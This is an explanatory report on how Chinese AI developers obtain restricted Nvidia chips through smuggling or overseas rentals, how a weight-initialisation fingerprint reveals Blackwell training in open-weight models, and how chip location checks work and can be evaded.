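If the 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s, they could do somewhat more 16-bit arithmetic than the 47,000 Blackwell chips in the reported INF Tech and ByteDance rentals. But the smuggled chips would be less useful for pre-training a large model because they went to many owners. Groups of a few dozen servers are better suited to running finished models, doing small experiments and generating rollouts.

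### Which way the hardware travels

In every documented case, the chips or servers went into or towards China. As of December 2026, no public report describes engineers carrying chips or servers out of China to a training site abroad. The four engineers who flew to Malaysia took storage drives, and the Nvidia servers were already there.

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a Chinese student who took six Nvidia chips home to China from Singapore in a suitcase. Six chips are of little use for training a large model. The documented shipments of thousands of chips involved freight and front companies.

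Chinese AI teams would have little reason to take restricted chips abroad. The chips are scarcer and more expensive in China than in Malaysia, where a company could usually rent them or have a foreign subsidiary buy them. A team that flew its own servers to Johor would give up machines it would struggle to replace, for work it could have done in China.

### How enforcement moves teams between the two routes

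Pressure on smuggling makes flying data abroad more attractive, and Huang and Lin presented the trip to Malaysia as one of the alternatives to smuggling. Leasing chips abroad also costs less when a team has only one model to train. The $6.9 million for a 60-day lease on 2,400 chips is a small fraction of the price of that many Blackwells, even before a smuggler's markup. Buying makes more sense for a team that needs chips every day for years.

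Restrictions on renting computing overseas could encourage smuggling. Under the BIS licensing rule of November 2026, a company could lose access to its rented cluster without breaking any law. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. A company facing that delay could afford a high price for smuggled servers in China, which nobody abroad can switch off. It is too early to tell whether the rule has increased smuggling.

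Switching to smuggled servers is also harder for large companies. ByteDance could hardly hide the 500 racks it would need to replace a planned cluster of 36,000 chips in Malaysia, but a start-up that needs 64 servers for a short RL run could use either smuggled servers or overseas ones. Both have legal alternatives in China, including Huawei's chips and the H200s that Beijing has approved, so some of the demand would shift to those.

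Some measures affect both smuggling and the rental of chips overseas. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking end users more strictly in late 2024, the risk rose for smugglers posing as cloud operators, but also for real operators with Chinese tenants, like the one in the Malaysian case. If Nvidia stops supplying an operator because it suspects diversion, as it did with Megaspeed, the operator's tenants lose future capacity even if no chips were diverted.

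## What Chinese teams have built with restricted chips

A Blackwell chip can leave a trace in a model, whether a Chinese team smuggled the chip or rented it abroad. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, searched for such traces in open-weight models. In November 2026, DePue reported that six recent Chinese models have traces matching Blackwell, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's leading models.

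### How a chip leaves a trace

Before training begins, developers give every weight a random starting value. Software calculates them from a single number called the seed, so the same seed and settings always give the same values. To fill billions of weights quickly, the chip divides the work among many parallel threads.

Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains why the number of threads matters. Each thread has its own fixed sequence of random numbers, and the threads take turns filling the weights. Changing the number of threads leaves the sequences the same but puts most of their numbers in different places. In this simplified example, A1 is the first number in thread A's sequence, A2 is the next, and so on:

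| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

In PyTorch, the training software DePue studied, a chip filling a large set of weights uses 2,048 threads per processor core. The Hopper chips (the H800, the H200 and the server version of the H100) have 132 cores and so use 270,336 threads. Among the Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores and use 303,104 threads, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152 and use 311,296. The thread count can therefore distinguish Hopper from Blackwell, but not an H800 from an H100.

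Training doesn't completely erase the weights' starting values. The weights for tokens that never appear in the training data stay almost exactly where they began, and most of the others keep a weak statistical resemblance to their starting values. A researcher can pick a seed and a number of threads, regenerate the starting values they would produce, and measure how closely the published weights resemble them.

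A weak resemblance is enough because there are so many weights. If a researcher compares 100 million independent values, the correlation that arises by chance has a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √100,000,000, or 0.0001. A correlation of only 0.01 would then be 100 standard deviations (100 sigma) above zero.

A search that tries enough combinations will find some good matches by luck. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, and calculated that the best match by luck alone would reach about 8 sigma. This is slightly cautious, since about one value in 6 trillion from a normal distribution lies beyond 7.3 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test that DePue reported reached 20 sigma. DePue's team checked each winning combination on weights left out of the search. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi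 K3, the team also confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips.

The developers of 24 models have publicly disclosed what hardware they used, and the method identified it correctly for all 24. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which Nvidia had said used the GB200. Twenty-four correct answers alone could not rule out an error rate of around 10%, but an error rate that high would be hard to reconcile with such strong matches.

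### Which models match Blackwell

DePue also estimated how many chips each run needed by dividing the run's total computation by what one Blackwell chip can do at 35% utilisation. Most of the estimates assume two to three months of training.

| Model | Weights released | Matching chips | Estimated number of chips | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
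| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | no separate estimate | |

All four companies recently switched from Nvidia's Hopper chips to Blackwell. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) and MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) all match Hopper. Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash, from August 2026, also matches Hopper, but its successor two months later matches Blackwell.

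Other companies do not seem to have switched. The newest models that DePue could test from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat 2.0, which Meituan says it trained on domestic chips. The method needs published weights, so it cannot cover a closed model like Qwen4-Max, the flagship Alibaba launched in mid-November.

The chip estimates have wide ranges, and DePue expresses little confidence in them, but two comparisons suggest that they are about right. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek used 2,048. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated that a run on the scale of Kimi K3 would take five days on 50,000 GB300s. Spread over two to three months, the same run would need about 2,800 to 4,200 chips, somewhat more than DePue's best estimate for K3 but well within the range.

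INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta would have been enough for most of these runs. Even the 300 servers in Malaysia, if they held eight H100s each, could do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 1,050 Blackwell chips. That is more than DePue estimates for MiniMax-M3.

DePue estimates that the hardware for all five runs would cost more than half a billion dollars at $70,000 per chip, a price based on ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. Renting would cost much less. For example, 3,000 chips rented for 90 days at $4 per chip-hour would cost about $26 million. These estimates cover only the final training runs, but developers also need chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers. DePue thinks the four companies have probably spent billions of dollars on restricted chips in all.

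### Location, ownership and other limits

A chip has the same number of processor cores in every country, so the method cannot show where the chips were. It also cannot show who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. Blackwell chips need a US licence to enter China, and nobody has reported such a licence. Using them inside China would therefore point to an illegal export somewhere in the supply chain, whereas using them in Malaysia or Thailand in early 2026 would not.

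A developer could also create the starting weights on one kind of chip and train the model on another, but it would have little reason to, because engineers normally create the weights on the cluster that will train them. In all 24 known cases, the pattern matched the hardware the developer had disclosed, which supports the link between the two steps. Still, the match is direct evidence only about the start of a run that may last months. Сизов (2026), in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, cautions that the companies did not necessarily train the models entirely on these chips.

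The MI300X, a chip made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, could produce the same pattern. DePue's team confirmed that it reproduces the Blackwell layouts when set to use 148 or 152 processing units. To tell the two makers' chips apart, the team used small differences in how they do one calculation. The chips would give different results for 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to Owen, 363 of the published values matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's.

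That test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. The US also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China, so a model that started on that chip would still have started on restricted hardware.

### Why reinforcement learning may leave no trace

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from existing weights, so a team that flies a model to Malaysia for RL does not give it new random values, and the model keeps the trace of the chips it was started on. The method therefore cannot detect trips for RL, the stage for which a team would have the best reason to carry weights out of China.

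Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which matches Hopper, and did all of its own training on Blackwell chips. Applying DePue's method to the weights Cursor inherited from Moonshot would presumably still indicate Hopper.

The same could be true of the Chinese models that match Hopper. Alibaba, Z.ai or Tencent may have started a model on Hopper chips and used rented Blackwells for RL months later. Nothing in DePue's results suggests that they did, but a Hopper match is much weaker evidence that a developer didn't use Blackwells than a Blackwell match is that it did.

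A later training stage can sometimes leave a trace in the weights, as it did in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code. Moonshot released the model six weeks before K3 and built it on weights that match Hopper, but DePue found that a small part of it matches Blackwell's B200 or B300. Developers sometimes add a new part to an existing model, such as a module that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up generation, and the new part needs its own starting values. Moonshot seems to have added this part on Blackwell. Without it, K2.7-Code would have looked like a Hopper model, no matter how much of its later training had run on Blackwell.

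Kimi K3.1 Pro shares a seed with K3, and DePue thinks it may be a checkpoint of K3 with more post-training. If so, it inherited its Blackwell pattern from K3, and Moonshot could have done the extra training on any chips. It also isn't independent of K3 as evidence, so the six matching models probably count as five separate cases.

### Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has drawn more scrutiny than any other model in DePue's analysis. Moonshot unveiled it in July 2026, and within days people had given two accounts of which chips Moonshot used to build it.

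Unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 inside China. According to Ferreira's summary of their account, two Chinese companies had Blackwell chips in their data centres, but neither had enough for K3, so Moonshot had to connect many eight-chip servers, some in different data centres.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the other account. He wrote that Moonshot had obtained servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kratsios called this a breach of US export rules, and that neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation. Kratsios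 published no technical evidence, and he described training only as the likely use of the chips.

DePue's analysis, four months later, supports Kratsios on the type of chip, since K3 matches the GB200 or GB300. It fits less well with The Information's account of eight-chip servers, which normally hold B200s or B300s. Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mainly in racks of 72. Moonshot may have started K3 on GB300s and used eight-chip servers for part of the work. Kimi K2.7-Code makes this more plausible because its added part matches the B200 or B300, which suggests that Moonshot had access to both kinds of Blackwell chip by mid-2026. Alternatively, The Information's sources may have been wrong about the servers.

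Connecting data centres would be much easier for RL than for pre-training. Ferreira's summary does not distinguish between the stages, so Moonshot may have pre-trained K3 in one place and spread only the RL across several.

In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that showed Moonshot renting 32 servers with B300 chips in China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Thirty-two servers would hold about 256 chips, roughly a tenth of DePue's estimate for K3. If the documents are genuine, they show that Moonshot had some Blackwell chips in China, but not that it pre-trained K3 there.

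Moonshot almost certainly created K3's starting weights on GB200s or GB300s, and it probably used Blackwell chips for most of the pre-training. It is unclear which country the chips were in, who owned them and where Moonshot did the RL. Both accounts could be true, since a company short of chips might use some in China and others in Thailand. In that case, K3's weights may have crossed a border during training. At 16 bits each, the weights total about 5.6 TB and would take around 12 hours to send at 1 Gbit/s, so Moonshot would not have needed to transport them by plane.

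Moonshot runs the finished model on much weaker hardware. According to Ferreira, it relies on H20 chips, which Nvidia designed for China, and recommends at least 64 of them for K3. Moonshot soon ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

People usually measure the gap between Chinese and American AI by how many months Chinese models take to match the abilities of American ones. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in October 2026, researchers at DeepSeek estimated internally that they were about three to six months behind the leading US models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. The headline of Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) also puts the possible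 gap at up to nine months, and attributes it to export controls and immature Chinese chips as well as the crackdown on distillation.

DeepSeek's researchers know their own models well and have little reason to exaggerate the gap in private. But they were estimating one company's position, and the result depends on which abilities they compared, because a model can be a month behind in mathematics and a year behind in long office tasks. Estimates based on released models also leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

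The estimate has hardly changed in a year and a half. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), which the security company Recorded Future published that May, also put Chinese models three to six months behind US ones. Because the two estimates come from different people using different methods, comparing them cannot reveal small changes. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) describes Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot as "creeping ever closer" to their US rivals.

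If the gap was already three to six months in May 2025, Blackwell cannot be the reason Chinese developers got so close. Their models from that time are consistent with training on Hopper chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which are Hopper chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. But American developers also moved to Blackwell, so using it may have kept DeepSeek and Moonshot from falling further behind.

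The newest Z.ai models that DePue could test match Hopper, yet AFP groups the company with DeepSeek and Moonshot. This suggests that a developer can stay close to the leaders without pre-training on Blackwell. It may still need restricted chips, since many Hopper chips have been under export controls for years, and Z.ai could have used Blackwells for RL without leaving a trace.

Training the best models takes only a small part of the computing that Chinese companies rent. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put overseas capacity at the equivalent of about a million H100s by the end of 2026, and projected 2.8 million a year later if the rules had not changed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the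 2,000 to 3,000 chips for Kimi K3 are equivalent to about 4,500 to 6,800 H100s, less than 1% of the 2026 figure.

A country that lost 30% of its computing could therefore still produce another K3. Companies would have to choose between training new models, running experiments and serving customers, and those with the fewest chips would have to give up the most. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were best placed because they had invested early in their own data centres and hardware. Start-ups like Moonshot and MiniMax might have to rent computing from these three competitors.

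### How much distillation explains

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer improve a model without finding every good answer itself. Reinforcement learning finds good answers by trial and error, which uses compute on many failed attempts. With distillation, the stronger model's developer has already run those attempts.

Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He claimed that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation and changed how it gained access to avoid detection. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

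Two hundred million exchanges is little data for pre-training but a lot for post-training. If each held 2,000 tokens, they would total 400 billion tokens, about 1.4% of the 28.5 trillion on which Z.ai pre-trained GLM-5. But DeepSeek-V3.2 used only about 85,000 prompts for RL, so 200 million exchanges could cover far more tasks than a developer would normally write for itself. Distillation on this scale could considerably improve a model's reasoning and programming, but it could not replace the months of pre-training that give a model most of its knowledge. Moonshot would have needed thousands of chips for K3 whether or not it distilled Claude.

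DeepSeek's internal estimate is the closest thing to a public measure of how much distillation helps. If the gap would grow from 3–6 months to nine months without distillation, then distillation saves DeepSeek about three to six months. That would make it one of the main reasons Chinese models are so close. But the estimate is a forecast, and DeepSeek might reduce the loss by doing more RL of its own.

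That response would need more chips. Distillation and rented computing are partly substitutes, because a team that can copy good answers has to generate fewer rollouts. A developer that loses both is much worse off than one that loses only one. Z.ai seems to be in this position. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The News International reports that American companies' measures against distillation had already delayed the model, and that the new limits on overseas computing could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai released a much smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

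### How much better algorithms explain

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the 2022 US restrictions pushed them to do this, because they could no longer count on plentiful Nvidia chips. They focused on efficient model designs and published much of their work, so that each company could build on the others' findings.

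Kimi K3.1 Pro, one such design, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion, or 3.7%, for each token. Training on a token therefore takes about a twenty-seventh of the computation it would take if the model used all its parameters. A model that used them all would probably be more capable, so the real gain is less than 27-fold, but it is still large enough that a few thousand chips can train a model of this size.

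Efficient design explains how DeepSeek could train a strong model on 2,048 H800s. It is a weaker explanation for the size of the gap between China and the United States, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American developers can read them. Chinese developers could catch up through algorithms alone only if theirs were better than the ones American companies use in private. OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders have no good way to check whether that is the case.

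Better algorithms also don't make chips less useful. DeepSeek became more efficient and then used its chips to train a bigger model. By DePue's estimate, it used about as many chips for V4-Pro as for V3, but each Blackwell chip can do more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H800.

### How much domestic chips explain

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024.

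That has begun to change. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the strongest counterexample. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in it, which fits what Meituan says about its training but does not prove it, since a developer could also create starting values with other software. According to a job posting found by Epoch AI, Z.ai trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips. Z.ai did not make the same claim in the posting about its main language models, which match the Hopper pattern.

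In China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, says Nvidia's chips make the best AI work faster and easier but are "no longer the only path". In the same article, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says Chinese companies still train on the most advanced Nvidia chips. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that training a leading model on domestic chips was difficult or impossible.

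Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, based on the companies' product plans and estimates of how many chips each can make. Supply may be the more immediate problem. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and buyers like DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips, Ho told Kok and colleagues. Hutong Research puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 55% in 2025, so domestic makers would have a lot to replace.

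Alibaba is more optimistic. In September 2026, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called its Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). In November, he told analysts that Alibaba's current chips could train its largest models. That may be true, but Alibaba has yet to demonstrate it with a published flagship model, since the newest Qwen models that DePue could test match Hopper. Wu does not expect production to increase until 2027 or 2028.

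Domestic chips are better at running finished models than at training them. Using them this way frees a company's Nvidia chips for training, but domestic chips cannot account for the models that match Blackwell.

### What Tencent expects to lose

On 18 November 2026, two days after the United States announced its licensing rule for overseas data centres, Martin Lau, president of WeChat's owner, Tencent, told investors that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*.

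Eastmoney's *腾讯高管谈最新收紧限制对AI影响* (2026) reports that Tencent's executives also said on the call that less computing power was now available to everyone, whether they rented it or built their own. They described the training of the current version, Hy4, as very efficient and expected the delay to affect the next version. They thought the restrictions would speed up the development of China's own chip industry in the long run.

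Tencent had recently tried to rent far more chips. In October it reportedly leased 100,000 from Oracle, an American cloud company, but Oracle dropped the deal in November, according to ServerNews' *Tencent* (2026). But in August 2025, Tencent had said it had enough chips to train models for several years. The company either needed more computing than it had expected or had found a chance to move much faster.

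Lau's statement is good evidence because companies rarely want to tell investors that a product will be late. But it is limited, because Lau didn't say how many months the delay would be, and it is easier for a company to blame Washington than its own engineers. Tencent expected no effect on its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said Tencent could run them with a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips.

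The News International reports that Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that it expects the time between its major releases to at least double if it loses all its overseas computing. That forecast is worse than Tencent's, which is unsurprising because Moonshot is a start-up without Tencent's data centres.

The models released in 2027 will be an imperfect test of these forecasts. American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same months that the US government restricted overseas computing, so if Chinese models fall nine months behind, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. If the gap stays at three to six months, Chinese developers may have found better algorithms, obtained enough domestic chips, or kept restricted chips that nobody has counted.

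## Why drives, chips and rented computing are hard to monitor

A government that wants to know whether a Chinese company is training a model abroad can inspect the drives the company's engineers carry, check where Nvidia's chips are, or find out who is using them. Customs officers can learn very little from a drive. Officials have good ways to locate a chip, but a rented chip is usually where its owner said it would be, so its location doesn't show who is using it. Someone has to examine the lease to identify a Chinese customer. The company renting out the chips is best placed to do this, but it also earns money from the lease.

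### What a customs officer can learn from a drive

An officer inspecting a drive can read its maker, capacity and serial number from the outside. If the owner has encrypted the drive, its contents look like random data to anyone without the key, so the officer cannot tell training data from personal videos and often cannot tell how full the drive is.

The officer can ask for the password, though countries differ on whether a traveller has to give it. In March 2025, a Malaysian officer with the password would have found spreadsheets, images and video clips, which any company might own. On the way home, the drives held model weights. Common formats for weights begin with a list of the model's parts and their sizes, so a specialist could recognise the file as a model and count its parameters. But the list does not show whether the developer was allowed to use the chips that trained the model.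 DePue's method might identify the type of chip, but not the country where it was used.

Many people carry this much data for ordinary reasons, so an officer who searched everyone with a bag of drives would mostly find people like film crews flying home with footage or geologists with survey data. Some scientific projects move far more. For the first picture of a black hole, published in 2019, astronomers shipped about 5 petabytes from telescopes around the world on half a tonne of hard drives. That was more than sixty times as much data as the four engineers carried.

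Teams can also send weights over the internet. A 500-gigabyte file is about as large as 70 hours of 4K video, which is little traffic for a data centre, and the sender can encrypt it. Searching every traveller's bags would hardly delay a model's return.

### Checks on where a chip is

Chips are easier to monitor because they are expensive, few companies make them, and each has a serial number and a secret key for proving its identity. In their September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald examine ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Six concern a chip's location. BIS, the exporter or an outside auditor could carry out most of these.

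| Check | What happens | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | An auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit, count chips and read serial numbers | High | Invasive | Expensive, and the operator can stage a display |
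| Fixed cameras | Inspectors watch the site by secure video | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Fake video |
| Directed video tour | Staff carry a camera where the auditor tells them | Medium | Relatively invasive | Fake video or staged equipment |
| Random return | The owner sends chosen chips to a US office within a day or two | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a chip registry and trained staff |
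| Response delay | Servers at known places time the chip's replies | High | Not invasive | Works only once the chip is running and connected |

"High" means a check is hard to evade even for a well-resourced company with links to a state. A sophisticated actor could get around a "medium" check, and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" check alone. The two researchers based these ratings on judgement, not tests.

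Documents are most useful for confirming that American companies do not sell directly to forbidden customers. Once a foreign reseller owns the chips, an auditor may need the reseller's records and help from its government to trace them.

Inspectors need a list of what should be in the building. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show how many chips went to a buyer over time, not how many should be at one site today. Even with a complete list, inspectors can be deceived, as allegedly happened with replica servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identities of the staff they meet, look for tampered labels and test whether the machines work. A stronger but slower test is to switch on a chip and use its key to verify its identity.

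Inspecting a site by video costs less than travelling to it, but software can now generate a convincing fake feed in real time. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Each fixed camera can also be placed in view of another, so that any tampering with it is recorded.

With random returns, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and have the owner send those chips by an established courier to an embassy or consulate, so inspectors would not have to travel to the site. If a tenth of an operator's chips were in China, a request for 22 chips would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). If only 1% were there, BIS would have to request about 230 for the same chance. The deadline has to be short, because a smuggler could otherwise have time to bring a requested chip back from China.

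Avellar and Grunewald think returning chips would barely disrupt operators, because technicians already replace failed ones. But in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, technicians replaced only about 0.45% a year, or about nine in every 2,000, so a request for 230 chips from a single operator would be a real disruption.

### How response time limits distance

Checking location by response delay relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond (ms). It has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

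maximum distance in km = round-trip time in ms × 200 ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 ms is at most 500 km away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take almost 20 ms even over a perfectly straight cable, so the chip cannot be in China. If the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, the limit would still be only 750 km.

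A chip in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, could easily pass this test. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 km away, so a reply takes at least 3.1 ms, and detours and routers could easily push that past 5 ms. Jakarta, almost 900 km away, is too far to pass. A 15 ms limit would allow all three locations and still rule out China.

A slow reply from a chip reveals little about its location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares chips in Tokyo and Shanghai that reply to a landmark server in Osaka. The signal from Tokyo takes 4.665 ms each way, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. The signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 ms, so that chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km, an area that includes most of East Asia. Internet routes can also be very indirect. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai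 was about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

In one real test, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) measured network round-trip times to a rented machine and checked them against its true location and 11 false ones around the world. The measurements accepted the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, but not the other two, so the method was better at excluding places than at finding the exact building.

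### How someone could defeat the timing

A smuggler gains nothing by delaying a chip's replies to a server in Singapore, since that only makes the chip look further away. A direct private cable can help by speeding the replies up, but they still can't travel faster than light. Timing is therefore much more reliable for chips supposedly in Malaysia than for chips supposedly in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A chip just inside China could answer a server in Hanoi within 1.5 ms, and ordinary network delays vary by more than that.

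Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculated how much this variation helps a smuggler. The verifier has to accept the slowest normal replies from chips that have not been smuggled, so a smuggler with a fast connection can use the spare time to hide extra distance, about 100 km per millisecond. They propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that replies do not pass through the owner's computers. In simulations, their system reduced the spare time to 2.60 ms, enough to hide about 260 km, and rejected every reply that came through 300 km of extra fibre. Nobody has yet tried the system on real chips.

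Someone with physical access might also extract the secret key and put it in another device, which could then answer from Singapore on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead. Their method matched chips correctly up to 100% of the time in small tests. Attackers could also hack the landmarks. In a study that IAPS cites, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a target's apparent position by about 700 km. That is too little to make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore, but enough to make a chip near a border appear to be on the other side.

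The high rating therefore seems right for showing that a chip in Malaysia is not in China, provided the chip's key is safe, but generous for finding a chip's exact location or for chips near China. Timing also cannot track chips in a crate, so it cannot detect that a smuggler has diverted them on the way from the factory until someone connects them. Even once connected, a chip that never contacts a landmark gives the verifier only a reason to investigate.

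### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already offers software that can do part of this. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, monitors the health and integrity of chips in data centres. It became generally available as a free service in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The software uses server data and response delays to judge whether the chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

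On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The announcement covers only neoclouds, so the requirement may not apply to a company that buys chips for its own use.

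The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, far fewer than the million H100 equivalents that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese firms to have overseas by the end of 2026.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator who installs the software can also disable or remove it. Nvidia could respond by refusing to sell that operator more chips, which is a serious threat to a growing cloud company but not to a smuggler who has already bought enough.

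Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says tracking prototypes already run on H100s.

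In November, lawmakers were considering adding the bill to the annual defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, backed a group of chip measures for that package on 3 December.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that these inspections need not be surprise visits, so operators could have time to move evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the practical point is sound. The Commerce Department could address it by choosing random inspections or checks based on response delay.

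### Why a rented chip passes every location check

A chip that stays in Malaysia passes every location check while it trains a Chinese company's model. The roughly 300 servers that the engineers used in March 2025 were in the data centre that leased them out. Inspectors could have matched every serial number, and each chip could have replied to a landmark server in Singapore quickly enough to pass a location check. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would also have passed, because they were in the building Indosat had ordered them for.

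Supporters of location checks say customers are protected because the checks don't show how a chip is used. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said the system would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". He was replying to critics who had compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal that would have given the government access to encrypted messages. The same limit means that better location software would not have revealed the Malaysian training run.

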